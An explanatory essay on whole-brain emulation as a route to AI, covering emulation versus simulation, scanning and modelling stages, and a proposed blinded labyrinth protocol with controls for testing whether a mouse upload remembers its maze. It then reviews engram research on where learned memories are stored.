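# Whole-brain emulation as a route to AI: the fidelity a mouse upload would need, and what it means for AI timelines

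## What whole-brain emulation is and why it counts as a route to AI

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into a computer. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail and turn the scan into a software model that, when run, would behave in essentially the same way as the original brain. The popular name is mind uploading, and an upload is an emulation of one individual, such as a particular mouse or person, including what that individual has learned. A common reference point is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop held by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The field has stayed small, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

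Neuroscientists would like to emulate a brain so that they can stop it, alter it and run it again. Others are interested because a working emulation of a human might amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at human level. Nobody has yet emulated even a mouse. In Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, mice come after snails and insects and before larger mammals and humans.

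For example, if a mouse has learned that food is at the end of the left arm of a maze and researchers then copy its brain, a successful upload should turn left in a virtual version of the maze without being trained.

### How a mouse chooses a turn

When the mouse reaches the junction, the sight of the walls, the smell of the floor and the touch of its whiskers set off signals in its neurons, the cells that carry and process information in the brain. A neuron maintains a small voltage across its outer membrane. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down, and if it passes a threshold the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels along its output fibre, the axon. Zanichelli and colleagues give firing rates for mouse neurons from less than one spike in a quarter of an hour to fifty or more a second. Estimates of the energy rodent cortex uses are based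 on an assumed average of about four spikes a second.

The axon ends at synapses, where one neuron acts on another. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect is the synaptic weight. In a simplified picture, the sights and smells where the mouse must turn excite some neurons whose activity favours a left turn and others whose activity favours a right turn. In this mouse, the weights leading to "left" are larger, so the left-turn neurons become more active and spikes travel down the spinal cord to the legs. The real circuit spans many brain regions, but the same sights can still produce different turns in two mice whose weights differ.

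The weights differ because activity changes synapses and neurons, a process called plasticity. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two kinds. In short-term plasticity, repeated firing briefly raises or lowers the amount of transmitter a synapse releases. Long-term plasticity works over minutes to hours, and neuroscientists regard it as the basis of learning. To keep learning, a model therefore needs update rules, which specify how activity and chemistry change synapses and neurons over minutes to days. A map of the synapses at one instant does not supply these rules.

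Food at the end of the left arm also triggers the release of dopamine, a neuromodulator. Neuromodulators change how whole groups of neurons respond, and they can act beyond the synapse that released them. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which a single release of dopamine remains detectable 20 micrometres away. Neuromodulators help explain why a hungry mouse runs for the food while a drowsy one with much the same wiring stays put. Sandberg and Bostrom counted about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators known by 2008, and thought an emulation would probably have to model all the modulatory interactions.

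A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. Its size varies enormously between animals. The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except those for human neurons and synapses, which come from *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons, the physician who led the 2025 report. Nobody has mapped the full wiring of a mouse or a human, and proofreaders are still correcting the maps of the larval zebrafish, so for these animals the synapse column gives counts from mapped pieces or a figure per neuron.

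| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | about 5,000 chemical synapses | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Fruit fly, adult | 130,000–140,000 | more than 50 million | about 0.04 mm³ |
| Zebrafish, larva | about 100,000 | about 75,000 in a piece of brainstem with 3,000 neurons | about 0.08 mm³ |
| Mouse | 63–70 million | 523 million in 1 mm³ of visual cortex | 420–460 mm³ |
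| Human | about 86 billion | roughly 3,000–6,000 per neuron | 1.2 million mm³ |

If the whole mouse brain were as dense in synapses as that cubic millimetre of cortex, it would hold around 230 billion of them. This extrapolation is crude, because about 52 million of the mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with a very different layout, and only 8.6 million are in the neocortex. The human figure is also rough. Schons remarks that a simulation with 600 synapses per neuron had five to ten times too few. Even so, the table establishes that from fly to mouse the number of neurons grows about 500-fold and brain volume about 10,000-fold, and that from mouse to human the number of neurons grows by a further factor of about 1,200.

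### Emulation and simulation

A program could reproduce a mouse's left turn at a junction without containing anything that resembles a mouse brain. Sandberg and Bostrom define a simulation as something that reproduces a system's outward results, and an emulation as something that also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of description.

They define the distinction formally. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs. A rule f gives the brain's next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g gives its outputs, O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. The model simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling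 of the states. Both kinds of model turn left in the maze, but only the emulation does so because of counterparts of the synapses that changed when the mouse found its food.

Applied strictly, the definition would rule out every brain model. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences in the starting state grow until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. By this standard, a mouse upload has to behave as that mouse might have, but need not repeat its every footstep.

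Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can learn the diarist's style and opinions well enough to write convincing new entries. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory from its copy of the trace in the brain or report that there was none. More training on the same diary would not fix this, because the diary contains far less information than is needed to specify the diarist's brain. Similarly, a log of the mouse's past turns may be enough to predict its next run through the familiar maze, but it is little help in predicting what the mouse would do if someone blocked the corridor.

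"Brain simulation" has no settled meaning outside the formal definition, even within one author's work. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a lay companion to the 2025 report, Schons calls large language models widely successful brain simulations, but in his essay he denies that they simulate brains, on the grounds that their architecture differs from the brain's. The guide's usage better fits the formal definition, under which a simulation's architecture does not matter.

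Experts disagree about how closely a model's internal workings must match the brain's. Zanichelli and colleagues call their minimum standard a "minimal brain emulation", and they count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. Schons's guide lists similar requirements: a verified wiring diagram, diverse neural and non-neural cells, connections that grow and disappear, neurons with several electrical compartments, interacting neuromodulators, millisecond timing and a virtual body. Meeting these demanding requirements would still not show that a model was accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, which researchers measure by comparing the model's predictions with the living animal.

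### From living brain to running model

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three stages: scanning, interpretation and simulation. First, technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into pieces that a microscope can handle, and image all of it at a resolution that shows the relevant structures. Software then corrects distortions and fills gaps in the scan, traces each neuron from image to image, finds the synapses, identifies the cell types and estimates the numbers a model needs, such as synaptic weights. Finally, the model runs on a computer with enough memory and enough bandwidth between its processors, along with a simulated body and surroundings to provide sensory input and carry out movements.

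Zanichelli and colleagues organise the 2025 report around three capabilities that do not line up with those stages: recording neural activity, mapping structure, and computational modelling that joins the two. Mapping covers the scan and much of its interpretation, and modelling covers the rest. Recording has no counterpart in those stages and takes place in the living animal, before the scan destroys the brain. Recordings help modellers set parameters that the wiring leaves open, such as how readily a given neuron fires, and provide a benchmark for checking the finished model.

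The addition reflects a doubt about how much a scan can reveal. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom considered it an open question whether one could deduce what a neuron or synapse does from its image, and they made demonstrating this one of their milestones. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still called inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge. The problem is acute for a mouse, because the largest recordings cover about a million neurons, or one to two per cent of the brain, at only two images a second. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure relates to function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can hope to measure both, and then applying this to mammals, where they mostly cannot. Nobody has tested at this scale whether a relation learned in a fly holds in a mouse.

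### Why a copied brain would be an AI

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that one could copy a patch of cortex without knowing why it is organised as it is, much as engineers can sometimes copy a machine without knowing why its designer built it that way. On their account, an emulation needs a database of the relevant low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Their example is coherent oscillations, in which many neurons fire in rhythm, and which may help the brain bind features into one concept. If the rhythm arises from the properties of the neurons and their connections, a correct model of those properties will produce it, whether or not the modeller knew to look for it.

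The argument about AI applies this to the human brain, which does human-level cognitive work. If that work consists of physical processes that a computer can reproduce, then a sufficiently accurate model of the brain would do the same work, and its builders would have a human-level AI without needing a theory of intelligence. They could also copy it, turning one emulated engineer into a thousand. On faster hardware, each copy could think faster than the original, though Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run slower than the brain if computing power is scarce.

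Several of the premises could fail. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that even if a computer could in principle compute whatever a brain does, a practical one might not be able to. Emulation also requires what they call scale separation, a level of detail below which individual events do not matter. A digital computer has such a level, because its logic can be copied without tracking individual electric currents. A turbulent fluid has no such level, and they concede that if brains lack one too, emulation is infeasible.

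The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum raises the same issue in *Everything and More*. He argues that if the connectome is enough, emulation is extremely difficult to engineer but looks feasible. If neurochemistry and other features of the brain's hardware also matter, how to achieve it is much less clear. He recommends a healthy scepticism. He also allows that emulation has less to achieve as a route to AI than as a route to immortality, since a copy with beliefs and desires might be intelligent even if it didn't preserve the person.

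Sandberg and Bostrom say that the builders of an emulation would need some theory of brain function to decide which data to collect and to tell whether the emulation was working. The defensible claim is that the builders must understand the parts well and the whole only a little, which is still much less work than having to explain intelligence first.

How much of a person the copy must contain depends on its purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that behaves and learns like a typical member of its species from an emulation of a particular individual, which keeps most of that individual's memories and skills. A generic human emulation might need years of schooling before it was useful to an employer, while an emulation of a trained chemist should already know chemistry. The maze tests, on a small scale, whether learned content survives copying. It does not test whether the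 copy could do a human job, a criterion Sandberg and Bostrom list separately and set aside as poorly understood.

An emulation could behave exactly as the original did and still leave open whether it is conscious and, if the original was a person, whether it is the same person.

### Three routes to AGI

Emulation differs from two other ways of building AGI. Brain-inspired AI uses general principles, such as a learning rule or a pattern of connections found in cortex, in a new system that does not copy any individual's brain or memories. The other approach designs AI without reference to the brain. Engineers start from a task and a body of data, and keep whatever works. Large language models, for example, begin with random weights, and training adjusts the weights each time the model's prediction differs from the text. Their "neural networks" are named after biology, but Schons writes in his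 guide that they have very little in common with brain tissue, and in his essay he compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings.

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over AI research. Its goal was well defined and seemed achievable by extrapolating from existing technology, whereas AI researchers had no clear way to measure how far they were from success. The comparison now looks less favorable to emulation. In October 2025 Schons wrote in the guide that language models surpassed humans in many cognitive tasks, while he considered no model of any animal's brain fully accurate.

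Zanichelli and colleagues mention another reason some people favour emulation, which is the hope that an AI whose architecture mirrors the human brain would be easier to align with human values. Schons says this was his main motive when he began, but that the speed of AI development has since made him less certain of it.

Work on emulation could also contribute to other routes to AI. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a partly successful emulation project might help AI research, for instance by producing an efficient model of cortical circuits and their learning rules that worked as a general learning system. A team trying to copy one mouse could therefore give engineers a new kind of brain-inspired AI before the mouse emulation itself worked.

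## Designing a test that shows a mouse upload remembers its maze

A model of a mouse's brain can reach the right place in a maze without remembering the maze, whether by luck, by learning it afresh, or because its builders knew the answer and let it leak into the model. A test of memory has to rule out all three explanations, and the field has not agreed on one that does. Zanichelli and colleagues count the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's main unsolved problems. They want checks that include behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as predictions of neural activity. A sound maze protocol can borrow from published experiments on living mice and from the blinding used in drug trials.

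### From training to the first run

Before training starts, someone outside the modelling team picks the reward's location at random from all the places in the maze that could hold one, and seals the result. Trainers let the mouse learn the maze until it reliably goes to that location. They check that it still does so when the reward is missing, because the upload will be tested without one. Technicians then preserve the brain, which kills the mouse, and scan it.

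Apart from the scan, the modellers receive nothing that depends on the goal. They may use data from other mice and recordings of this mouse's neurons from before it entered the maze, but not film of its runs or neural recordings from after training began. They finish the model, the simulated body and the software that links the two, deposit a copy that nobody can alter, and write down how they will score the result.

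A separate team, also not told where the goal is, builds the virtual copy of the maze, so it cannot make the corridors leading to the goal differ from the rest. If the reward was water, the simulated body has to send the brain thirst signals, because a mouse that isn't thirsty has little reason to look for water. The upload starts at the entrance and runs the maze with no reward anywhere in it. No one breaks the seal until scoring is finished.

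The ban on early rewards matters because mice learn fast. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which single mice had free access to a large maze for a night. Ten of the mice were thirsty, and one spot deep in the maze supplied water. All ten found it in under 2,000 seconds, and after about ten drinks they typically travelled to it efficiently. At least five improved abruptly, within a few minutes. An upload with working plasticity but no memory of the maze might learn just as fast, and after an hour of simulated time with water rewards, it would behave as if it remembered the maze.

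Unrewarded runs carry the opposite risk, that the upload learns the water has gone and stops looking for it. The experimenters can prevent this by restoring the upload's saved starting state before each run, which is impossible with a living animal. A frozen emulation can't relearn the maze through its synapses, because their weights stay fixed. But its ongoing activity might still carry a trace of a recent reward, so the ban on rewards should apply to it too. After the scored runs, the experimenters can put water in a new place. An upload with accurate update rules should then learn the new route after roughly ten rewards, as the living mice did.

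### Choosing the maze

The simplest candidate is the T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left arm and a right arm. At a November 2025 panel of connectome researchers, recorded in Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025), one speaker proposed it as a starting point but granted that a left-or-right choice holds very little information. Individual mice also tend to favour one side, so an upload might turn left because the original mouse favoured left, not because it remembers the maze.

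In the Morris water maze, a mouse swims in a round pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. It learns the platform's position from landmarks around the room. Experimenters then usually remove the platform and measure how long the mouse searches each quarter of the pool, so the standard procedure already includes a test without reward. An upload would need a simulated body that can swim and a visual system good enough to recognise the landmarks. Scoring by quarters gives four possible answers. Finer scoring is possible, but the mouse's search is spread out, so the boundaries between answers become arbitrary.

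The labyrinth that Rosenberg and colleagues built branches like a tree, with 63 T-junctions. A mouse passes through six of them to get from the single entrance to one of 64 dead ends. One dead end has a water port, which gives a drop when the mouse pokes it and then shuts off for 90 seconds. Late in the night, about 75% of the journeys from the entrance to the port were perfect, and the fastest took about two seconds. Many of these perfect journeys brought no water because the port was still shut off, so trained mice do run the route without being rewarded every time.

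The labyrinth is also well suited to simulation. The mice ran in darkness, under infrared cameras, so a virtual version needs no visual scenery, though it does need to give the upload realistic touch and a sense of its body's movement. It would also lack any scent marks the mice might have followed. Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the mice relied on such marks by rotating the maze 180 degrees, so that any marks pointed to the opposite dead end. Three of four mice still went to the correct port on their first entry, without visiting the false location. The fourth went to the false location once and then to the port. After the rotation, however, the mice collected water at about 0.7 times their earlier rate and visited the false location 1.8 times as often. An upload in an odourless maze might therefore do somewhat worse than the mouse did, even with its memory intact.

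A crude virtual version of the maze already exists. According to Medical Xpress (2021), Rosenberg and Zhang turned the labyrinth into a video game for their fellow graduate students, who learned the route after about as many successes as the mice. The game supplies the layout but little of the sensory detail, such as what a mouse feels with its whiskers, because people playing on a screen don't need it.

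| Maze | Possible answers | Chance that one upload is right by luck | Uploads that must all be right to reach 1 in 64 | What the virtual copy needs most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze | 2 | 1 in 2 | 6 | One realistic junction |
| Morris water maze, by quarters | 4 | 1 in 4 | 3 | Swimming and distant landmarks |
| Labyrinth | 64 | 1 in 64 | 1 | Touch and self-motion in the dark |

### Odds, and the price of a brain

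With two equally likely goals, a model that guesses at random is right half the time. With a goal behind six two-way junctions, its chance falls to (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. Rosenberg and colleagues also count turning back as an option at each junction, so they describe six three-way choices. That makes 3⁶ = 729 sequences, or about 9.5 bits, which they round to a "10-bit" decision. For judging an upload, 1 in 64 is the fairer figure, because the water could be in only 64 places and mice strongly prefer to keep going forward, so the option to turn back adds little difficulty.

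The figure of 1 in 64 seems to assume that an ignorant mouse chooses evenly among the dead ends, and mice do nothing of the kind. In the labyrinth they visited the most popular ends more than ten times as often as the least popular, and favoured the outermost ends over the innermost by a factor of 2.2. Drawing the goal at random solves this problem. Let G be the goal, drawn evenly from N places, and let X be the place where the upload goes. If the upload has no information about G, then

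P(X = G) = Σ P(X = x) · P(G = x) = (1/N) · Σ P(X = x) = 1/N,

where the sum runs over all places x. The upload's preferences cancel out. They would not cancel if the experimenters chose the goal themselves, since they might happen to pick an end that every mouse likes. Even with a random draw, a sceptic could fairly point out that the goal had landed on a popular end, which is one reason for the controls.

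These odds matter because each upload would be expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron in recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100. At that price, the 63–70 million neurons of a mouse would cost between six and seven billion dollars. Bringing a whole brain down to $100 million would require a price of about $1.50 a neuron. Even then, six T-maze uploads that all chose correctly would cost $600 million and provide the same evidence against luck as one $100 million labyrinth upload.

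The labyrinth test can also provide strong evidence when some uploads fail, which matters for a new technology. If a team makes three uploads, at least two would succeed by luck half the time in a T-maze, but in only about one in 1,400 sets of three in the labyrinth. Partial success is also informative. An upload has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the first four turns correctly, so one that gets them right and then goes wrong might have a faded memory or come from an inaccurate scan.

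A single run is a poor test of an upload's memory. Trained mice began only about half of their visits with a trip to the water and started the rest by exploring, so even a perfect copy would fail a single run about half the time. A better test runs the upload many times from the same saved state, with different random noise in its neurons, and counts the dead end it reaches first most often as its one answer. Repeating the runs reduces the noise but doesn't increase the number of animals tested. A faulty model that always went to the same dead end would have a 1 in 64 chance of that end being the goal, and if it was, the model would reach the goal in every run. An analyst who counted a hundred such runs as independent successes would report overwhelming evidence for a memory the model doesn't have.

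### Controls

One comparison is an upload of an untrained sibling. The sibling should also spend a night in the labyrinth, but without water, as half of the mice did in Rosenberg and colleagues' experiment, so it knows the corridors but has no goal. If its upload also heads for the sealed location, the trained mouse's upload probably succeeded because of the virtual maze, the simulated body or a general preference among mice.

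A mouse trained to a different goal is even more valuable. Its upload should go to its own goal and ignore the first mouse's. That result would rule out the possibility that training merely makes mice bolder or faster in a way that happens to favour one part of the maze. Because the second goal is drawn at random separately, the mouse also serves as a second test, and the chance that both uploads are right by luck is 1 in 4,096. If the budget covers only two brains, it would be better spent on two mice trained to different goals than on one trained and one untrained.

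The remaining control requires only computing time. The modellers take the successful upload and shuffle its learned weights, so that each synapse receives the strength of another one. If the shuffled model still runs to the goal, the copied weights did not guide it. The shuffle must be limited, because a model with scrambled weights might be unable to walk, and its failure to find the water would not show that it had lost the memory. Exchanging weights only between synapses of the same type, in regions that plausibly hold the memory, should leave a model that walks and explores but no longer knows the route. Modellers can make hundreds of such shuffles and count how many reach the goal. The control depends on knowing which weights learning changed, and it would miss a memory held in the pattern of connections, which shuffling leaves in place.

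### Passing for the wrong reason

Engineers have to decide how activity in a model's neurons moves its simulated body, and this link can produce behavior that observers credit to the brain. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems presented a virtual fruit fly that walked, groomed and fed, and social media posts described it as an upload. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that works on brain emulation, objected that the brain model merely switched on walking and grooming routines already written into the body model. The foundation argued that with such a body, even a random number generator could appear to behave like a fly. It added that the virtual surroundings may have been so simple that only one action was correct at each step.

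A ready-made walking routine is less of a problem in the labyrinth, because an upload can walk well without knowing which of the 64 ends holds the water. The turns are a greater risk, because someone must specify which pattern of activity counts as "turn left", and a team that knew the goal could adjust this specification until the upload ran well. Six adjustments, one for each junction on the route, would be enough to write the goal into the software by hand, perhaps unintentionally. The protocol therefore keeps the team ignorant of the goal. The team should also develop the link between activity and movement on data from untrained mice and use it unchanged in every upload, including the controls.

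Tuning the model on the trained animal's behaviour has the same effect, though less obviously, because a model fitted to films of the mouse's runs would go to the water even if the scan were blank. Mouselike wandering is also weak evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues wrote a program with no neurons that moved through the labyrinth using just four turning probabilities, such as how often a mouse alternates left and right. It searched with about 87% of the efficiency of real mice.

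For these reasons, the Carboncopies Foundation argues that an emulation should be scored on how well its internal activity matches that of the living brain. The maze protocol can include part of this. During the mouse's last runs, the trainers could record as many of its neurons as they can reach and seal the recordings along with the goal. After the upload is scored, they could compare the recordings with its activity. A match would be good evidence that the upload chose its turns the way the mouse did. Using the same recordings to build the model would invalidate both the comparison and the maze test.

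### What the public tests require

Manifold, a website for betting play money on future events, has a question about when someone will upload an animal. It resolves positively if researchers train an individual animal so that its behaviour differs testably from that of its peers, scan its brain, simulate that brain on a computer, and find the learned behaviour in the simulation. They must also publish the result in a peer-reviewed journal or pass whatever validation academia accepts by then. Any trainable animal counts, including a worm.

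These conditions capture the main idea because they exclude a generic model that only does what every member of the species does. They don't cover the odds of a lucky result, blinding or controls, which are left to the journal's reviewers. An upload of a single worm that had learned to avoid one smell could satisfy them with one bit of memory. A mouse upload that passed the labyrinth protocol would easily meet them once its makers published the result.

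Aspirational Neuroscience, a community founded by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, has set an easier test, offering $100,000 to the first group that decodes a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of synaptic connections. The team would not have to run an emulation; it could work out from the scan where the mouse had found water. Zeleznikow-Johnston, in *The Memory Decoding Challenge*, says a rat's route through a maze or a zebra finch's individual song would clearly count, but not large muscles that reveal frequent exercise. Manifold's *When will the Aspirational Neuroscience Memory Decoding Prize be won* also rules out signs of disease or chemical exposure, because the information must be something the brain represented, not just a physical effect on it. A full emulation that reproduced learned behaviour would also win, but Zeleznikow-Johnston calls that too high a bar for now.

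The organisers have yet to settle what counts as "non-trivial". Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) reported in December that the main prize was still open. The organisers had given four papers $25,000 each for progress towards it and had begun drafting example studies to show what would qualify. The labyrinth is one way to quantify the threshold, since a decoder that names a dead end from a scan has a 1 in 64 chance of guessing correctly, the same as an upload.

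Decoding is easier mainly because it doesn't require a model of most of what a brain does. An upload must turn sensation into movement throughout the run, so an error at any point can stop it from reaching the water. A decoder needs only some structural difference that reliably correlates with the goal. Hayworth (2019), in *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize*, wrote that simulating a brain from maps of its structure and molecules would take many more decades of research, but proposed that scientists try to read a simple memory, such as a mouse's fear of a sound, from images of its preserved brain.

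A decoder can also learn from other animals. At the 2025 panel, Helene Schmidt, who studies the wiring of the hippocampus, suggested teaching ten or twenty mice different sequences of obstacles and then predicting from each connectome which sequence that mouse had learned. Another speaker proposed adding animals until the correct predictions were statistically significant, even if nobody understood all the differences between the brains. That would be prohibitively expensive with whole brains at $100 million each, but several panellists expected that a limited region would be enough. An audience member thought that memories of places might require the whole hippocampus, which would mean reconstructing almost half the brain.

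The decoding test is easier but proves less, because a decoder might succeed by finding a by-product of learning that plays no part in the mouse's choice, whereas an upload's copied synapses have to produce the turns. The two tasks may also be more alike than they look. One questioner at the panel argued that working out what a set of strong synapses means requires working out the activity they cause, which is already a kind of simulation. A panellist replied that other experiments could supply this knowledge in advance, as a reader knows the alphabet before opening a book.

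The panellists' guesses for the first successful decoding ranged from two to five years, while their moderator, Paul Middlebrooks, guessed more than thirty. In response to a question on Brain Inspired about how a learned path would show up in synapses, Schmidt guessed that it would be in CA1, one part of the hippocampus, but said that researchers do not know exactly which connections to examine.

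## What in the brain stores a learned maze

A scan will capture the mouse's memory of the maze only if it records whatever learning the maze changed in its brain. Neuroscientists call these physical changes an engram. They can now identify cells that take part in an engram, but they disagree about which features of those cells hold the information, and therefore about how much a scan has to measure.

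### Memory without activity

A scan can probably leave out the pattern of firing at the moment of death. Surgeons who operate on the aorta sometimes cool a patient to about 18 °C and stop the circulation, which silences the brain's electrical activity for many minutes. The patient usually wakes with old memories intact. In the 1950s Andjus and colleagues cooled rats to just above freezing, until their hearts stopped, and reported that the revived rats still remembered tasks they had learned beforehand. A memory that existed only as signals circulating between neurons would not have survived either treatment.

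The memory must therefore lie in something that persists when firing stops. Synapses and the molecules inside cells both do, so the cooling experiments aren't evidence for one over the other. They also reveal little about very recent memories, which need time to stabilise. A drug that stops cells making new proteins causes amnesia if given to a mouse straight after a lesson, but not if given a day later. It would therefore be wise to wait at least a day after the last rewarded run before preserving the brain, but not months. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, cites experiments in which the birth of new neurons in the hippocampus gradually made precise memories vaguer.

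### Where the route is held

The hippocampus, which lies beneath the cortex, contains neurons called place cells, each of which tends to fire when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. A mouse running through the labyrinth therefore activates a sequence of these cells, and a new environment activates a different set. In the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus that receives much of its input, only 2–4% of the main cells are active in any one setting, according to earlier work cited in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall* (Liu, Ramirez and colleagues, 2012). When Liu and colleagues compared the cells active in two different boxes, they found no more overlap than expected by chance.

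A mouse needs more than a map of places to choose which way to turn, and with practice its turns may stop depending on the map. Packard and McGaugh (1996) trained rats to find food in one arm of a cross-shaped maze, always starting from the same side, and then tested them from the opposite side. From there, a rat relying on its memory of the food's location should make the opposite turn, while a rat relying on habit should repeat the old one. Most rats went to the food's location after about a week of training, but after another week most repeated the old turn. When the researchers numbed part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that supports habits, the well-trained rats went back to choosing the food's location, which showed that the place memory had survived even though habit had come to control their behaviour.

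An upload of only the hippocampus could thus have a good map of the labyrinth but lack whatever a practised mouse uses to run it. To check which kind of memory the upload has, experimenters could start it from an unfamiliar junction in the virtual maze after the scored runs. It should still reach the water if it remembers the place, but end up somewhere else if it relies on a fixed series of six turns.

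Even a simple memory involves much of the brain. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* (2022) reports a search of 247 regions of the mouse brain for cells involved in one fear memory, which identified 117 regions as likely to hold part of the engram. Reactivating several groups of cells together produced stronger recall than reactivating one group, though the researchers tested only some of the 117 regions this way. The result makes it less likely that a scan of CA1, the part of the hippocampus where Schmidt expected to find a learned path, could supply the whole memory, but such a scan might be enough for a decoder.

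### Bringing a memory back with light

Liu and colleagues tested whether activating the cells that took part in learning was enough to bring back a memory. They altered mice so that recently active neurons in the dentate gyrus made channelrhodopsin, a protein that lets blue light trigger a spike. The drug doxycycline in the animals' food prevented this labelling, so the researchers could choose when it happened by removing the drug.

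For five days the researchers placed the mice in box A and shone light into the dentate gyrus through an implanted fibre. Mice freeze when frightened, and these rarely did. The researchers then withdrew the doxycycline, gave the mice electric shocks in box B, restored the drug, and returned the mice to box A. They had never been shocked there, and they behaved normally until the light came on, when they froze.

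At first, twelve mice froze for only about 15% of the time under the light, compared with about 60% typically when mice return to a box where they received shocks. Shortening the labelling period from two days to one, which reduced the number of irrelevant cells labelled, raised the figure to about 25% in five mice. Stimulating both sides of the brain raised it to about 35% in six. Light had no such effect on twelve mice that had visited box B without shocks, or on twelve shocked mice whose cells carried only a fluorescent protein. Another five mice were shocked in box B, but their cells had been labelled in a harmless third box. They did not freeze either, so the memory depended on which cells the light activated.

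This is good evidence that the labelled cells give access to the memory, but they may not contain all of it, because when they fire they drive other regions through connections that the light doesn't change. Freezing is also a single response, whereas a mouse in the labyrinth has to choose one of 64 dead ends. Liu and colleagues note that they showed the cells were sufficient for recall but did not show they were necessary.

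In 2015 the same laboratory, led by Susumu Tonegawa, used this method to separate a memory from the strengthening of synapses. Some mice received anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein synthesis, immediately after the shocks. The dose was high enough to prevent lasting synaptic strengthening but low enough to allow the labelling (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017, *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*). A day later the drugged mice froze much less than the others in the box where they had received the shocks. But when light activated their labelled cells in a different box, they froze as much as the undrugged mice. The next day, in the original box without the light, they were amnesic again.

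In undrugged mice, the labelled cells had stronger synapses and more dendritic spines, the small protrusions on which most excitatory synapses sit. The drug prevented both changes, but labelled cells in the dentate gyrus still connected more often to labelled cells in CA3, the next stage of the hippocampus, than to other CA3 cells. The 2016 review *What is memory?* concludes that the pattern of connections stores the memory and that synaptic strength makes it retrievable. Hoshiba and colleagues give synaptic strength a larger role, since it helps select which cells will fire together, and regard it as crucial for both encoding and recall.

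This disagreement matters less for an upload than it first appears to, because the upload would have to recall the maze from natural cues, such as the feel of the walls, without anyone using light to activate the right cells. If the modellers copied all the connections but got their strengths wrong, the upload might, like the drugged mice, have a memory that natural cues could not trigger. It would then fail the test even if *What is memory?* is right about storage. A scan therefore has to capture the strengths of the connections as well as the connections themselves.

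Decoding may have the opposite problem, in that a decoder might find a water location that the living mouse could no longer recall. Mice usually forget what happens to them in infancy, but *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023) reports that light on cells labelled during shocks at 17 days of age made the animals freeze at 63 days. *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* (2022) describes a similar recovery of a much weaker memory, of which object in a box had moved. A day after training, the mice no longer showed any sign of remembering this, but the memory could still be recovered. If a decoder found a forgotten water location, it would have read the scan correctly, but a faithful upload of the same brain would have to search the maze for the water.

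### Erasing a skill by shrinking synapses

If a learned behaviour depends on synaptic strength, reversing the synaptic changes that learning made should remove the behaviour. To test this, Hayashi-Takagi, Yagishita and colleagues (2015), in *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex*, built a molecular probe that collects in spines that have recently grown or appeared and shrinks them under blue light. Mice carrying the probe in their motor cortex learned to stay on a rotating rod, but lost the improvement when the researchers shone blue light on the cortex. The light had no such effect on trained mice without the probe.

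To test whether the effect was specific, the researchers also shrank spines in the same area of cortex that had grown while the mice learned a different movement task. The mice kept their skill on the rod. Hoshiba and colleagues report that more than half of the spines enlarged by learning to walk along a beam had not been enlarged by learning the rod task. The two tasks shared more neurons than synapses, which suggests that a record of the active cells alone would distinguish skills less well than a record of synapses could. UNC School of Medicine's *Erasing memories of mice with a beam of light* reports about 100 labelled spines in each of 10–20% of the neurons.

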